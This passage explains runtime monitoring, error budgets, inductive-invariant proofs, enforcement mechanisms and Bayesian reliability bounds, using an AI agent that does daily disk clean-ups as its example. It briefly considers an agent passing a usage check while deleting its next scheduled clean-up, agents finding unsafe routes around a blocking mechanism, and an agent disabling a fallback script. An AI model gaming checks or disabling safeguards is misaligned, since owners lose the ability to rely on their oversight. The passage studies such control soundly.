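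Bauer and colleagues found that 44% of the formulas in their experiments were not monitorable in LTL3. Mascle and colleagues found that all of them are monitorable in the robust logic. The gain for "always up" is small, however, because no finite log can settle the two middle questions. After the log "up, up, down", the four answers are false, undecided, undecided and true, and they never change again. A server that was down for one minute in a year gets the same four answers as one that was up for only one minute.

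### Availability budgets

An owner can tell these two servers apart by counting the minutes of downtime, as is normal in site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines a service-level objective (SLO) as a target value or range for some measure of the service, such as the percentage of time it is available. Engineers often describe availability targets by their number of nines, so 99% is "2 nines" and 99.999% is "5 nines". *Site Reliability Engineering(SRE) and Observations on SRE Process to make tasks easier* (Puli, 2022) defines the error budget as 100% minus the SLO.

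An SLO of 99.9% over 30 days allows downtime of 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or 43.2 minutes. With one log entry a minute, the server may have 43 "down" entries, and the 44th violates the SLO. This requirement is finitary, with H = 43,200.

Unlike "up for 30 days", it can sometimes get a positive verdict early. Suppose that the first n entries include d "down" entries. The monitor can report "true" once the server would meet the target even if it were down for all the remaining minutes, that is, once

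d + (43,200 − n) ≤ 43.

With no outages, this happens at minute 43,157, only 43 minutes before the end. Every minute of downtime delays it by another minute. The verdict "false" can come much sooner, at minute 44, if the server is down from the start. In general, if the period has N minutes and the budget allows B "down" entries, the earliest possible "false" is at minute B + 1 and the earliest possible "true" is at minute N − B:

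| Target over 30 days | "Down" entries allowed | Earliest "false" | Earliest "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 432 | Minute 433 | Minute 42,768 |
| 99.9% | 43 | Minute 44 | Minute 43,157 |
| 99.95% | 21 | Minute 22 | Minute 43,179 |
| 99.999% | 0 | Minute 1 | Minute 43,200 |
| 100% | 0 | Minute 1 | Minute 43,200 |

With a stricter target, a failure can show sooner and a success takes longer to confirm. The last two rows are the same because the downtime budget for 99.999% is about 26 seconds, which is too short to measure with a log that has one entry a minute.

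Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains how to set up alerts so that staff can respond before an incident uses up too much of the budget. An alert after 20 minutes of downtime is useful even though the requirement is still undecided, because it warns staff that only 23 more "down" entries are allowed.

An error budget does not restrict when downtime occurs or how it is divided into outages. One 43-minute outage uses as much of the budget as 43 one-minute outages, and an outage at the busiest hour uses no more than one of the same length at night. An owner who cares about the length of outages can combine the budget with a repair deadline.

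The budget is finitary only if it applies to a particular period. *Calendar-aligned SLOs*, a guide from Nobl9, which sells SLO software, reports that most teams use a rolling window, such as the most recent 30 days. If the owner requires the server to meet the target in every rolling window, a log with 44 "down" entries within any 30 days is a bad prefix. But like G up, this requirement has no good prefixes, because after any log the server could go down for the next 44 minutes.

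A rolling display can hide a past violation because it reports only on the current window. After an hour-long outage, it shows that the server has missed its target. Once the outage is more than 30 days old, it shows the server meeting the target again, although the requirement that every window meet the target remains violated.

Consecutive fixed periods of 30 days have a different weakness. A server that is down for the last 43 minutes of one period and the first 43 minutes of the next has an 86-minute outage but still meets the target in both. A rolling window would catch this outage. A promise about every fixed period also has no good prefixes, even though each period can be judged when it ends. To guarantee a verdict, the owner has to limit the number of windows. "Every rolling window within the first year" is finitary, with H = 525,600, but places no requirement on the server after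 that year.

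## Proving that a condition holds forever

An owner who knows how the system works can keep the original "always" requirement and prove it. A short proof can cover every future step.

### Inductive invariants

The usual proof relies on an inductive invariant. This is a condition on single states that has three features:

1. It holds in every state in which the system can start.
2. If it holds in a state, it also holds after any step that the system can take from there.
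3. Every state in which it holds satisfies the requirement.

The condition holds at the start, so by feature 2 it holds after one step, then after two, and so on without end. By feature 3, the requirement also holds at every step. The proof works for runs of any length because it only involves single states and single steps.

*Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020) expresses the three features as set inclusions. Let Σ₀ be the set of starting states, I the states in which the invariant holds, post(I) the states the system can reach from I in one step, and P the states the requirement allows. Then I is an inductive invariant if Σ₀ ⊆ I, post(I) ⊆ I and I ⊆ P.

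The obvious candidate for I is the requirement itself, but it often lacks feature 2. Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy*, illustrate this with a game in which a dealer and two players pass tokens. The second player starts without a token. The game is either active or inactive throughout, and it has three moves:

- In an active game, the dealer can pass a token to the first player.
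- In any game, the first player can pass a token to the second.
- In an inactive game, the dealer can pick up a new token.

The requirement is that the dealer and both players never all hold tokens at once. Suppose the game is inactive and both players hold tokens but the dealer doesn't. This state meets the requirement, but the dealer can break the requirement by picking up a token. The game can never reach this state, but the requirement alone doesn't exclude it.

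The proof works with a stronger condition: "either some player has no token, or the game is active and the dealer has no token." This condition holds at the start, remains true after each of the three moves, and rules out the forbidden state. Finding such a condition is usually the hard part of the proof.

### A disk that never fills up

Suppose a server writes its logs to a 100 GB disk and goes down if the disk fills up. The logs grow by at most 2 GB an hour. Every 24 hours, an AI agent carries out a clean-up episode that must leave at most 50 GB in use. Assume a clean-up takes no time. The owner requires that usage always stay below 100 GB.

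This requirement is not inductive, because a disk with 99 GB in use satisfies it but may be full within the hour. "Usage never exceeds 98 GB" has the same defect, since 97 GB can grow to 99 GB. Both conditions leave out how long the logs have been growing. Let u be the usage in GB and t the number of hours since the last clean-up. The following condition is an inductive invariant:

u ≤ 50 + 2t and t ≤ 24.

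- **Start.** The system starts just after a clean-up, so t = 0 and u ≤ 50.
- **Steps.** If t is below 24, an hour passes. Then t rises by 1 and u by at most 2, so u is still at most 50 + 2t. If t is 24, the agent cleans up, which resets t to 0 and brings u down to 50 or less.
- **Requirement.** Since t is at most 24, u is at most 50 + 48 = 98, which is below 100.

Usage therefore never exceeds 98 GB, whether the server runs for a week or a century.

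The same argument works for any disk of C GB whose logs grow by at most g GB an hour, if clean-ups every T hours each leave at most c GB and c + gT < C. The owner can use this formula to choose the schedule. If c is 50 GB, the clean-ups must be less than 25 hours apart. If they are 24 hours apart, c must be below 52 GB.

### What each episode hands to the next

The proof lets a grader judge each clean-up separately. When the episode ends, the grader reads the disk usage and passes the agent if 50 GB or less is in use. The grader can always decide whether this condition holds, unlike "the disk never fills up". The proof shows that the disk never fills up if every episode passes.

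An episode can fail its condition without causing an outage. If the agent leaves 60 GB and the logs grow by only 1 GB an hour, usage peaks at 84 GB. The grader should still fail the agent, because the owner can't count on slow growth. A good average isn't enough either. An agent that leaves 30 GB one day and 70 GB the next averages 50 GB, but the disk could fill up 15 hours after the second clean-up.

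The condition also has to cover everything else that the next day depends on. Suppose the agent gets usage down to 50 GB but deletes the file that schedules the next clean-up, or leaves a program running that logs 5 GB an hour. The agent would pass a check of disk usage and still cause an outage. The owner can extend the condition to require that the next clean-up is scheduled and the logging settings are unchanged. A grader can check both when the episode ends.

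### What the proof assumes

The conclusion about the disk depends on three assumptions about the future:

- The logs never grow by more than 2 GB in an hour.
- A clean-up always runs when it is due.
- Every clean-up leaves at most 50 GB in use.

Each of these three assumptions is itself an "always" claim. A single hour with 3 GB of new logs refutes the claim about growth, a missed clean-up refutes the claim about the schedule, and a clean-up that leaves 60 GB refutes the claim about results. No log can confirm any of them. The proof is therefore a conditional certificate, meaning finite evidence for a claim together with the assumptions the claim rests on. It shows that if all three assumptions hold, the disk never fills up.

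It may seem that the owner has only exchanged one unconfirmable claim for three. The exchange is still useful, because the owner can support each assumption separately, for example with a limit on how fast programs may write logs. The owner can also monitor the assumptions and learn of trouble before the disk is full:

| What goes wrong | When a monitor can report it | Time left before the disk can be full |
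|---|---|---|
| A clean-up leaves 60 GB | When the clean-up ends | 20 hours |
| After a clean-up that left 50 GB, the logs grow by 5 GB an hour | An hour later, at 55 GB | 9 hours |
| No clean-up runs when usage is 98 GB | When the clean-up is due | 1 hour |

A monitor for the original requirement would report "false" only once the disk was full. An alarm at a fixed level such as 90 GB would go off earlier, but it could also go off every day, since usage may reach 98 GB when everything is working. The bottom row shows that this schedule leaves little time to react to a missed clean-up. If clean-ups ran every 12 hours, usage would peak at 74 GB, and a missed clean-up would leave 13 hours to react before the disk was full.

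Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, apply this idea to vehicles with neural-network controllers. If the assumptions behind a safety proof fail, the proof no longer guarantees safety, and the vehicle should switch to a backup controller, carry out a recovery manoeuvre or ask a human for help. These assumptions often can't be observed directly, so the researchers use monitors to estimate the probability that each one holds, then combine the estimates. In case studies of a mountain car and an underwater vehicle, the combined estimate predicted safety violations better than the individual monitors did.

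They also warn against assumptions that are too strict. If a proof assumed noise-free sensors, its monitor would raise the alarm almost all the time. An unrealistically low growth limit for the disk would have the same effect.

Assumption monitors can miss violations too. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that calculates a journey's length from GPS readings and assumes one reading per line. If the line breaks disappear from the input, one version of the program uses only the first reading and returns a wrong distance. The monitor raises no alarm because the numbers it checks all look normal.

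### Monitors that use a model

Unlike the three-valued monitors described earlier, a monitor with a model of the system can ignore continuations of a log that the model excludes. Henzinger and Saraç, in *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, define such a monitor's verdicts relative to a set A of traces that the system may produce. The verdict on a property is "true" if every continuation of the log that belongs to A satisfies the property, and "false" if none does.

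Such a monitor can confirm that an error will never occur. In an example from Bollig, a system produces a normal signal for any number of steps, then either an error or a different signal r, and then only the normal signal forever. While the monitor has seen only normal signals, its verdict on "no error ever occurs" is "undecided". If r appears, the verdict becomes "true", because the model contains no trace with an error after r.

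A model can also let us refute a requirement that we could not otherwise settle from any log, such as "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement." Henzinger and Saraç assume that if a second request arrives before the system has acknowledged the first, no acknowledgement will ever follow. Under this assumption, two requests in a row refute the requirement.

For the disk, let A be the set of traces that start with at most 50 GB in use and satisfy all three assumptions. The proof shows that usage stays below 100 GB on every trace in A. Under Henzinger and Saraç's definition, the verdict on the requirement is therefore "true" before the log has any entries. A clean log adds nothing to this verdict and is useful only for testing whether the real system still satisfies the assumptions that define A.

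A monitor therefore needs a way to report that an assumption has failed. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", for observations that no trace in the model could produce. An error after r in Bollig's example would get this verdict, and so would a clean-up that leaves 60 GB, even though the disk isn't full.

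Cimatti and colleagues also show that assumptions can let a monitor reach a verdict earlier. Suppose that event a must occur within 10 seconds and event b must not occur within 20. Without assumptions, the monitor can't report "true" until the 20 seconds are over. If it can assume that b never occurs within 10 seconds of an a, and a occurs at second 10 with no b so far, it can report "true" immediately.

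### Counterparts in control theory

Control engineers use similar proofs for quantities that change continuously. An invariant set is a region of states that the system never leaves once inside. Engineers can prove that a system never reaches a forbidden state by finding a barrier certificate. In its simplest form, this is a function B of the state that is at most 0 in every starting state, is above 0 in every forbidden state, and never increases while the system runs.

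For the disk, B = u − 50 − 2t is such a function. It is at most 0 after a clean-up and doesn't increase afterwards, because u grows by at most 2 GB an hour. But if the disk were full at any time in the 24 hours, B would be at least 100 − 50 − 48 = 2.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives a physical example, a ball that drops from a height H and bounces forever. The requirement is that it never rise above H. If x is the ball's height, v its velocity and g the acceleration due to gravity, the invariant is

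2gx = 2gH − v² and x ≥ 0.

The equation expresses conservation of energy. Since v² can't be negative, x can't exceed H. During flight, both sides change at the same rate, 2gv, so the equation remains true. A bounce reverses v but leaves v² unchanged. The proof doesn't require calculating the ball's path.

The closest counterpart to a series of episodes is recursive feasibility. It applies to controllers that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. A plan can be acceptable for every step it covers and still end in a state from which every further plan breaks a rule. A controller is recursively feasible if, whenever it has an acceptable plan now, it will also have one at the next step. Designers often ensure this by requiring every plan to end in an invariant set. The 50 GB limit serves the same purpose in the clean-ups, because it makes each episode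 end in a state from which the next 24 hours are safe.

### What blocking can guarantee

An owner can install a mechanism that prevents a system from doing something, instead of proving that the system will never do it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analyses mechanisms that monitor a system's steps and stop the system when it is about to break a rule. These mechanisms can't use information about future steps, and they have to reject a forbidden run after a finite time. He proves that they can therefore enforce only safety properties.

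Mechanisms that monitor a system and halt it before a violation can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is the rule that no user may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A finite log can show a violation, but the mechanism can't prevent one, because it can't stop time. If the limit counted the system's execution steps instead, the mechanism could enforce it by halting the system before the count ran out, though the user would still be waiting.

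Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turn this into a general criterion. They distinguish actions that the mechanism can block from events that it can only observe, such as failures and clock ticks. A rule is enforceable only if every violation comes from an action that the mechanism can block. Their examples are two rules with a limit of three time units:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. The mechanism can enforce this by refusing logins.
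- A delivery must follow every request within three time units. The mechanism can't enforce this, because the violation comes with the fourth clock tick.

A mechanism can enforce "the agent never deletes the database" by refusing the command, as with the rule about logins. "The server is always up" is more like the rule about deliveries, because a crash is not a request that anybody can refuse, and halting the system would also take the server down. In general, blocking can prevent an agent from doing something, but it can't guarantee that the agent does its job.

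In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002) study monitors that can insert actions as well as stop a system. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) notes that such monitors can also enforce some liveness properties. On the server, such a monitor could start a standby machine after a crash, but the owner would have to assume that the standby machine always starts.

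Blocking can guarantee one of the three assumptions about the disk. A program that refuses to write more than 2 GB of logs an hour enforces the growth limit but loses some log entries. Blocking can't make a clean-up run on time or free enough space.

### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, apply enforcement to agents built on large language models (LLMs), which act by calling tools such as database queries. The developer writes rules in a formal language, for example that the agent must identify a customer before it looks up an order. Their system, Agent-C, then handles each tool call as follows:

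1. The model proposes a call.
2. Agent-C retrieves any data that the rules mention, such as who placed the order.
3. It adds the call to the record of earlier calls. A solver, a program that tests whether logical formulas can be true, checks whether some continuation of the record could still satisfy the rules.
4. If so, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another.
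5. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error message, which has no effect on the data.

Agent-C blocks exactly the calls that would turn the record into a bad prefix. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a record complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows.

They tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, with two leading models of 2025:

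| Model | Conformance to the rules, without and with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4%, 100% | 71.8%, 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7%, 100% | 66.1%, 70.6% |

The proof predicts the 100% figures, so the task completion figures are more informative. They show that blocking did not make these agents less useful, but about a quarter or more of the tasks remained undone even with perfect conformance.

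Agent-C can also handle rules about what must happen later, such as "after opening a file, close it", but it can't force the model to close the file. If the model ends the session with the file still open, Agent-C records that the run ended in an error. The theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end without an error.

Other evidence on how blocking affects task completion is less favourable. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in such agents. In one study, also on τ-bench, a mechanism blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on a single study. Agent-C may have done better because it blocks every call that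 breaks a written rule, so its agents cannot switch to another route that the rules forbid.

### Undecidability

One objection to relying on proofs is that nobody can automate the search for them in general. *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* states that in most interesting settings it is undecidable whether a suitable inductive invariant exists, which means no algorithm can answer that question correctly for every system and every requirement of the given kind.

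This does not prevent anyone from finding a proof for a particular system. The owner of the disk chose the schedule and the 50 GB limit, and could choose them to make the proof easy. Engineers can often design systems this way, but a general algorithm would have to handle every system, however badly designed.

Some kinds of system also have a decision procedure. If the log records usage in whole GB and time in whole hours, the disk has only 101 × 25 = 2,525 possible states, and a program can check them all. For systems that follow differential equations, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that an algorithm can decide whether a proposed condition is an invariant if the condition is a formula of real arithmetic. The calculation may still take too long.

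For larger systems, researchers have automated part of the search for extra conditions that make a requirement inductive when added to it. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022) presents one such method. Frenkel and colleagues break one complicated proof into several simple ones. Some of their steps reason backwards from the forbidden states, which can make the necessary conditions much simpler. They demonstrate their approach on Paxos and Raft, two protocols that let a group of computers agree on a decision.

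Checking a proof is often easier than finding one. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program includes a proof that the program obeys the rules. The user's computer checks the proof before running the program and then needs no monitor. Because of undecidability, a failed search for a proof doesn't show that the program violates the requirement.

### Whether the model fits the system

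A more serious objection is that a proof is about a model, while the owner cares about the real system. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* illustrates this with the bouncing ball. If somebody renames the file containing the ball's proof "car", the proof still succeeds when rerun, but it doesn't make any car safer. The model doesn't fit real balls either, because it assumes that they lose no speed when they bounce.

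The same work describes a partial remedy called ModelPlex, which derives a monitor from the proof. While the machine runs, the monitor checks whether the model allows each control decision and measured movement. If not, a fallback takes over. A real ball would fail this check because it bounces back more slowly than the model predicts. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the monitor detects a deviation at the earliest possible time, when the fallback can still prevent harm if the rest of the model is correct.

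This remedy depends on having a safe fallback. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) acknowledges that every model deviates from the real robot, and has the robot stop when the monitor finds a deviation. Stopping is safe for the robot because a stationary robot doesn't run into anything, but a server that has to stay up can't use stopping as a fallback. The owner of the disk could instead have a simple script delete the oldest logs whenever a clean-up leaves more than 50 GB. This loses some logs but keeps the server running, provided the script works.

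The formal requirement may also fail to express what the owner wants. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which language models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A proof or enforcement mechanism that starts from a wrong translation guarantees the wrong condition.

The least supported assumption about the clean-ups is that the AI agent will leave at most 50 GB every time. The owner can check the growth limit against the server's settings and the schedule against the scheduler's code, but has no comparable model of the agent. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks done by LLM agents. The main evidence for the assumption is therefore the agent's record in past clean-ups. An agent with a perfect record could still have a small, fixed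 chance of failing at each clean-up, and over an unlimited number of independent clean-ups it would almost certainly fail at some point.

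## What a finite record without failures supports

Suppose the agent that cleans up the disk has passed all of its first N clean-ups. The owner can use statistics to estimate the risk of a later failure, given some assumptions.

We start with the simplest assumptions. The agent fails each episode with the same unknown probability p, whatever happened in earlier episodes, and the grader notices every failure. The second assumption does not always hold in practice, because some faults appear only after an episode has ended.

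### The 3/N bound

An agent with failure probability p passes N episodes in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians commonly reject every value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/N. After 100 clean episodes it is 3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%.

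This limit is a 95% confidence bound. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that this means software worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. The probability that p is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a small p was before the tests.

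Reducing the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many episodes. With one clean-up a day, a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 days, or more than eight years. Higher confidence requires more episodes, since the 99% bound is about 4.6/N. Salako and Zhao mention that the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act). Testers would need about 46,000 demands without a failure to have 99% confidence in that figure.

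### Survival over many episodes

An agent that rarely fails any one episode may still be very likely to fail at some point. The chance of passing n episodes in a row is (1 − p)^n:

| Failure probability p | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 5,000 episodes | 50,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | Practically 0 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |

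Every row approaches zero, as it would for any fixed p above zero, because each further episode multiplies the chance of no failure by 1 − p. An agent with a tenth of the failure probability lasts about ten times as long but still fails eventually.

The 3/N bound is therefore of little help over long periods. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, p could still be 0.3%. If it is, the agent has a 97% chance of passing the next 10 episodes and a 74% chance of passing the next 100, but only a 5% chance of passing another 1,000.

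### The chance of repeating the record

The owner may want a single probability that the agent will pass the next m episodes, instead of a bound on p. Bayesian statistics provides one, but it needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for p before any episodes. The uniform prior treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The chance of passing k episodes is the average of (1 − p)^k over all values of p, which is 1/(k + 1).
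2. In the same way, the chance of passing k + m episodes is 1/(k + m + 1).
3. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of m further successes after k successes, which is (k + 1)/(k + m + 1).

After 99 successes, the agent has a 99% chance of passing the next episode, a 50% chance of passing all of the next 99 and a 10% chance of passing all of the next 900. The chance of passing every episode approaches zero as the number of future episodes grows.

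Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the corresponding result for software that runs continuously. With a flat prior on the failure rate, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. It therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours, so an observer with no other information would have to see a billion hours without failure to conclude that the software has an even chance of lasting a billion more.

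Littlewood and Strigini admit that a flat prior is rather unrealistic, so they also consider an observer who has some faith in how the software was developed. This observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the software has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours raise it by only four percentage points.

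### How long the tests would take

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out the cost of testing software to the standards of life-critical systems. Their example has a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, so on average it runs for about 10 billion hours before it fails. They calculated the expected length of a test that ends at the first failure:

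| Copies running at once | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A test that ends at the first failure also has a high chance of giving the wrong verdict. To keep error rates acceptable, the test in Butler and Finelli's example has to run until the third failure, which takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

These figures assume that tests run no faster than normal operation. Systems that seldom receive an input can be much easier to test. If the software receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time for a single copy drops to 1.32 years. Daily clean-ups can also be tested faster than they normally occur. If a trial takes ten minutes and the owner runs 100 copies of the server at once, 3,000 trials take five hours instead of eight years.

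Such trials are informative only if they resemble the real work. Littlewood and Strigini require that test cases be statistically representative of operational use, and they warn that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. An agent that passes 3,000 trials on copies of last month's disk may not have handled the kind of file that next month's software will write.

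### A prior probability of perfection

Under the uniform prior, the probability that the agent lasts forever is zero, however long its record, because this prior spreads its probability evenly over infinitely many values of p and gives none to p = 0 exactly. The result changes if the owner starts with a positive probability that the agent is perfect.

Suppose the owner gives p = 0 a probability of 10%, spreads the other 90% evenly over the remaining values, and then sees 99 successes:

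- A perfect agent is certain to produce this record, so perfection keeps its full weight of 0.1.
- An imperfect agent produces it with an average probability of 1/100, so imperfection keeps a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.
- The probability of perfection is now 0.1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 92%.

Since an imperfect agent fails eventually, 92% is also the chance that the agent never fails. After 9 successes the figure would be 53%, and after 999 it would be 99%. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that this approach has an advantage for long-lived systems, because the probability that software is free of faults is a lower limit on its chance of surviving any period.

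However, the 92% depends heavily on how the owner spreads the other 90% of the prior probability. An even spread implies that an imperfect agent fails half of its episodes on average. Strigini and Povyakalo call the apparent caution of this assumption deceptive. Agents that fail that often would almost all have failed within a few episodes, so a short clean record is enough to make perfection look likely. The same record is much weaker evidence against imperfect agents that fail only once in a hundred episodes.

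They therefore look for the worst case. Let P be the prior probability of perfection. They prove that the least favourable prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure probability q, so that the chance of m more successes after k successes is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(k+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^k].

The chance of m more successes is lowest when q is intermediate, because the record makes a large q very unlikely, and an agent with a tiny q is unlikely to fail in the next m episodes. With P = 10% and 99 successes, the worst value of q is about 1.4%, which gives a 48% chance of another 99 successes. If the remaining 90% of the prior probability were instead spread evenly over all values of q, the chance would be 96%.

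The same formula gives the guaranteed chances for other priors and longer periods:

| Prior probability of perfection | Repeating the record | Lasting ten times as long again | Never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 90% |

The last column equals the first because, over an unlimited period, the worst case is an agent with a failure probability so small that the record could not have revealed it. The clean record therefore leaves the guaranteed chance of never failing at what the owner believed at the start. Over limited periods, the record does help. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a safety system in a car model. If the assessor starts at 50% and the whole fleet drives for a year without a failure, the chance of another such year is above 80%.

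*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this worst-case method, known as conservative Bayesian inference, to assessors who can say more about p. The assessor states how likely p is to lie in each of several ranges, and the method finds the worst prior that is consistent with those probabilities.

In Salako and Muhammad's main comparison, the assessor wants a 99% chance that the software will handle the next 46 demands. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough, by the formula (k + 1)/(k + m + 1) with k = 4,602 and m = 46. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to very small, small and larger values of p, the chance of failure on each demand. Under the worst prior that fits those probabilities, the assessor needs between about 39,000 and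 47,000 demands without a failure, depending on where the ranges begin and end. One failure raises the total to 9,229 under the uniform prior and to between about 52,000 and 63,000 under the worst prior.

Ranges also show how hard it is to tell a perfect agent from a nearly perfect one. Suppose the owner assigns a 10% probability to the agent being perfect, 20% to its failure probability being above zero but at most 1%, and 70% to its failure probability being higher. A long clean record can rule out the higher failure probabilities. But in the worst case, agents in the middle group almost never fail, so the record cannot rule them out. The guaranteed chance that the agent never fails therefore stays below 10/(10 + 20), or about 33%, however long the record is.

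By contrast, a single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. If the owner has no other information about p, the worst-case chance of future success is then also zero. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this as realistic. When a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers normally withdraw it and look for the fault, and the repaired product needs a new argument.

### Whether an AI agent could earn such a prior

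The 10% in the example was an assumption. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest justifying such a figure by using a verification method known to catch a high share of all faults, or by pointing to earlier products of the same process that turned out to be faultless. They expect avoiding all faults to be a realistic goal mainly for inherently simple products.

An agent built on a large language model is a poor candidate for p = 0, because nobody has a proof that covers everything it does in a clean-up. Language models also usually choose their output by random sampling, which can leave a small probability of a harmful command even when a good one is far more likely. Such an agent has a small p, which is very different from p = 0 over an unlimited number of episodes.

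The records of earlier agents are weaker evidence about a new agent than its own record. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, consider three products from one family that have each handled 10 million demands without a failure. For most of the priors they tried, an untested fourth product had only about a 75% chance of doing the same. Once the fourth product had handled 10 million demands without a failure, its chance of handling another 10 million without one was above 90%, even without the other three records. This last chance is better than 50:50 because their priors favour very small failure probabilities.

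A new version of an AI model is like the fourth product. The owner can use the old version's record only to the extent that the two versions are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini note that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software.

In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) propose two ways to estimate a prior for aircraft software. Researchers could ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given standard would ever fail because of a certain type of flaw, or count the systems that have been in service without such failures. The second method suits software that stays in use for decades, but developers replace AI models much sooner.

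The owner has a better chance of justifying a prior for a small program that runs alongside the agent, such as the fallback script that deletes the oldest logs. A short script may be simple enough to prove correct, and it would then enforce the 50 GB limit even when the agent fails. The owner would still have to stop the agent from disabling the script.

Near-perfection is enough if an agent only has to avoid failure for a limited period. Strigini and Povyakalo call such near-perfection quasi-fault-freeness. For example, an agent that fails one episode in a million has a 99% chance of passing the next 10,000, although it will still fail eventually.

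Rushby and colleagues argue that aircraft certification already works one period at a time. When regulators approve a new type of aircraft, flight tests support confidence only in, say, the first six months of operation with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

The server's owner could extend the agent's approval in the same way. Under the uniform prior, 99 clean episodes justify 11 more at 90% confidence, the resulting 110 justify another 12, and so on. Each approval looks safe on its own, but the chance that the first seven all turn out well is about 48%, and it falls towards zero as the approvals continue. Only a prior that gives perfection a positive probability can prevent this, because the chance that every approval turns out well is then at least that probability.

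### Failure probabilities that shrink

A perfect record is also possible for an agent that is never perfect, provided it improves fast enough. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be its failure probabilities in successive episodes, all below 1, and suppose that the episodes are independent. The chance of passing all of them is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

This product is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the chance of passing n episodes is at most e raised to minus the sum of their failure probabilities, so it goes to zero if that sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the failure probabilities from some episode onwards add up to less than 1. The chance of any failure from then on is at most that total, so the agent has some chance of passing all those episodes, and it also has some chance of passing the finitely many before them.

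It isn't enough for the failure probabilities to approach zero:

| Failure probabilities | Sum | Chance of passing n episodes | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, … | Infinite | 1/(n + 1) | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25, … | About 0.64 | (n + 2)/(2n + 2) | 50% |

The top row matches the uniform prior, under which the probability of failure in the next episode after k successes is 1/(k + 2), or 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The owner's confidence that the next episode will succeed keeps growing, but too slowly to leave a positive probability that the agent never fails.

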